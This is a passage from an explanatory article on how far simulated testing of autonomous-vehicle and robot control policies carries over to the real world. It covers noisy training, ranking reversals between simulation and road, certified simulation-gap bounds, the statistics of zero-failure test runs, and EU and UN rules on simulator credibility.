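But CaRL differs from the other planners in much more than its exposure to noise. Its reward covers progress, safety and comfort, which the benchmark also measures, while the imitation planners learned to match human trajectories. CaRL also trained on the consequences of its own driving, in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. PDM-Closed didn't train at all and still beat every imitation planner under strong noise. The imitation planners had practised recovering from perturbed positions through data augmentation,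 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with disturbances. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of reward design, closed-loop training and the flexibility of the policy.

To separate them, a team could retrain CaRL without added noise and at each of the three noise levels, using several seeds per level and changing nothing else. It should also test constant errors, such as weak brakes or a steering offset, which the benchmark's zero-mean noise doesn't represent.

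### Rankings that reverse on the real vehicle

Even a complete grid doesn't show whether the policy that does best in simulation will also do best on the road. Maghsoumi and Fallah call reversals in ranking between simulation and the road "performance flips" and attribute them to policies that exploit flaws in the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth dynamics or perfect sensing. Their paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements, but policy A on the forestry vehicle is an example, since it did best in simulation and poorly on the real machine.

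A team that takes only its best simulated policy to the test track cannot detect a reversal. It needs to drive several policies, including some that ranked lower. One way to summarize the result is to compare every pair:

agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

This measure, known as Kendall's tau, is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. It is 0.8 for the val14 scores with no noise and with strong correlated noise, because only one of the ten pairs of planners, PLUTO and PDM-Closed, changes order. Four of the five planners still lost between a quarter and a half of their score, so a high value doesn't mean that the scores stayed similar.

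Sometimes two policies rank differently in simulation and in real tests only by chance. Suppose one policy is 0.1 seconds per lap faster than another, both in simulation and on the track, but the team can drive only enough real laps to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.2 seconds. The team will then measure the slower policy as faster about 31% of the time.

Maghsoumi and Fallah also recommend sensitivity curves, which plot performance against a growing disturbance. They are particularly concerned about racing policies that perform well up to some limit and then fail abruptly. The braking example has such a limit. The policy trained with 20% variation stops the car for any delay up to 0.31 seconds. With a delay of 0.35 seconds, the car hits the barrier at 3.5 m/s, and with a delay of 0.4 seconds, it hits at 5.3 m/s. A single test with a delay of 0.3 seconds would not reveal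 these collisions.

For the same reason, average delays are a poor guide. Suppose a car's computer sends 50 commands per second, and 99% arrive after 20 milliseconds but 1% take 300. The average delay is only 23 milliseconds, yet a long delay occurs about every two seconds, and at 20 m/s the car travels 6 metres before the late command takes effect. Maghsoumi and Fallah advise reporting the full distribution, or at least its 95th and 99th percentiles, along with the computer hardware and the rate of each control loop. They also suggest stress tests with a slower control loop and with some sensor data missing. For racing, they suggest measuring path-tracking error, abrupt steering and departures from the track as well as lap time, because a car can set a fast lap while close to spinning.

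### Certified bounds on the gap

Some researchers try to bound the difference between two models mathematically instead of sampling it with test drives. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple deterministic model f with a detailed noisy simulator g, which takes the place of reality. They look for a function G of the state s and command a such that

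| E[g(s, a, w)] − f(s, a) | ≤ G(s, a),

where w is the simulator's random noise and E averages over it. The bound can be tight where the simple model works well and wide where it doesn't. This suits modelling errors that depend on what the vehicle is doing, such as the effect of an unmodelled load. The method has four steps:

1. Choose sample states so densely that every possible state is close to one of them.
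2. From each sample state, apply every permitted command in the noisy simulator many times, and compare the average next state with the simple model's prediction.
3. Fit the smallest function G that covers all the differences, then widen it to allow for sampling error and for the states in between.
4. Design a controller for the simple model that still completes the task under any disturbance up to G.

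One test of the method used a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method assumed that the detailed simulator was deterministic. With that version's controller, the robot collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same starting point in Gazebo, a noisy simulator. With the controller based on the new gap function, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

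This directly shows that a design can fail because it assumes repeatable physics. It doesn't test noisy training, though, since a planning algorithm calculated both controllers. The remedy is also closer to worst-case design than to random noise, because the controller has to handle every disturbance within the bound, however unlikely.

Sangeerth and colleagues give a guarantee of 95.95%, but it applies only to the robot's expected, or average, path. The average path can miss an obstacle even when some individual runs hit it. For example, if the average path passes half a metre from a wall and individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, about 5% of them hit the wall. Sangeerth and colleagues leave the robot's actual path for future work.

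The percentage itself also needs caution. The method limits the chance of a sampling error by

variance bound / (allowance² × number of runs).

For one position coordinate, the paper's values of 0.007, 0.01 and 1,000 give 0.07, not the reported 0.0028. Using the stated values throughout would lower the guarantee to about 57%, so either some of those values are misprints or the guarantee is much weaker than it appears. The proof also limits the error for each state and command separately, whereas a robot passes through hundreds of states in one run. These problems don't affect the collision counts of 44 and zero, which are more persuasive evidence than the guarantee.

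Certification will be harder for a car because its model has more state variables. Halving the distance between sample states multiplies the number of samples by 8 for the TurtleBot model, which has three variables, and by 32 for the kinematic bicycle model, which has five. A model that includes tyre forces and actuator delays has even more variables.

### What zero failures can show

Zero collisions in 1,000 runs doesn't mean that the robot never collides. If the true probability of failure is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% satisfies

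(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For the new TurtleBot controller, this limit is 0.3%, or one collision in about 330 runs. The old controller's 44 collisions put its rate between roughly 3% and 6%, so the new controller collides less often, though its rate may not be zero.

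The limit rises quickly if failures occur:

| Failures in n runs | Upper limit with 95% confidence | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |

A good policy can easily fail such a test. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Comparing two policies also takes many runs. A team needs about 12,000 runs of each to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, if the difference is to be twice its standard error. Most of the hardware experiments described earlier had fewer than a hundred runs.

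The runs have to be independent samples of the conditions that matter. If a team builds 1,000 runs from 20 road layouts with 50 noise draws each, and failures depend mostly on the layout, it effectively has 20 samples, and zero failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 14%. All the TurtleBot runs began at the same point, so the 0.3% limit applies only to that starting point. A team also has to restart the count when it changes or retrains the policy. If it corrects the policy after a crash and repeats the same runs with the same random numbers, a clean result shows mainly that the correction worked for those runs.

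Rare conditions need separate tests. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is on an icy road. A random sample of 3,000 drives would include only about three icy ones, too few to estimate the failure rate on ice. If the team instead runs 3,000 icy drives and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on ice is below 1 in 1,000, and therefore that ice adds less than one failure per million drives overall.

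All of these limits describe the simulator. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to the same event over a whole drive. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d.

More runs reduce the uncertainty in the simulated failure rate but do not reduce d. If d is 2%, the real vehicle could still fail on about one drive in 50, even after a million simulated drives without a failure. Nobody can measure d directly for a complete drive in traffic, so evidence for a low real failure rate has to include evidence that the simulator is accurate.

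The right noise for testing may differ from the right noise for training. A designer can exaggerate noise in training if that produces a better policy. A simulator used to estimate a failure rate should vary as much as the real vehicle does, because otherwise the estimate will be too high or too low. Stress tests with stronger noise are still useful for finding the point at which a policy fails, but the proportion of failures in them doesn't predict how often the policy will fail on the real vehicle.

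### Rules on simulator credibility

Vehicle regulators accept simulated tests as evidence under certain conditions. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets these conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It permits a combination of simulation, test-track driving and driving in real traffic, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For example, the car must keep its lane for at least five minutes beside another vehicle and avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more.

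To use simulated results, a manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible in five respects:

- capability, meaning what the tools can do and what risks they carry
- accuracy in reproducing real data
- correctness of the data and algorithms
- usability, including the training that users need
- fitness for the vehicle and the conditions under assessment

Assessors judge the credibility of simulation tools by how the manufacturer manages and describes its models, the team's experience, the origin of the data, and the work done on verification, validation and uncertainty. Their assessment defines the range of conditions in which the tools can support an approval. A simulator validated on dry roads could therefore be credible for dry roads but useless as evidence about ice. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking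 but left the part on credibility unchanged.

For a noisy simulator, validation has to cover the spread of its predictions as well as their average. One check is to simulate each real test drive many times and find the range that contains 90% of the simulated stopping distances. About 18 of 20 real stopping distances should fall within their ranges. If only 10 do, the simulator is inaccurate or varies too little, and if all 20 fall near the middle of their ranges, it varies too much.

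The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. Global Technical Regulation 26 isn't automatically binding, because each participating country goes through its own process and may decide not to incorporate it (NHTSA, the US road safety agency, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

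The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation as a safety-assurance approach, which relies on audited management systems and credible tests instead of fixed performance figures. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft required manufacturers to document their simulators' assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, estimate the numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. It set no minimum accuracy, only that quality should be proportionate to the risk, which is understandable because an error of 10 centimetres is trivial on a motorway but serious in a car park. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so benefits from such rules.

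In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for judging virtual test environments. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the method covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application under Regulation 185, but must still meet the regulation's requirements.

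These rules apply to the simulator that produces the evidence, which can be different from the one used for training. A manufacturer could train a policy on a crude bicycle model with heavy noise, then test it in a detailed simulator checked against real drives. Using separate simulators is also good practice because a policy can't learn to exploit flaws in the test simulator unless the training simulator shares them.

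Assessors may also be able to request tests that the manufacturer didn't choose. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would let them ask for different starting conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions, up to and sometimes beyond the limits of the conditions the vehicle was designed for. The requests would have to be reasonable, and the simulation tools would have to support them. If a simulator can't vary brake delay or road friction, an assessor can't use it to test how the policy handles changes in them.
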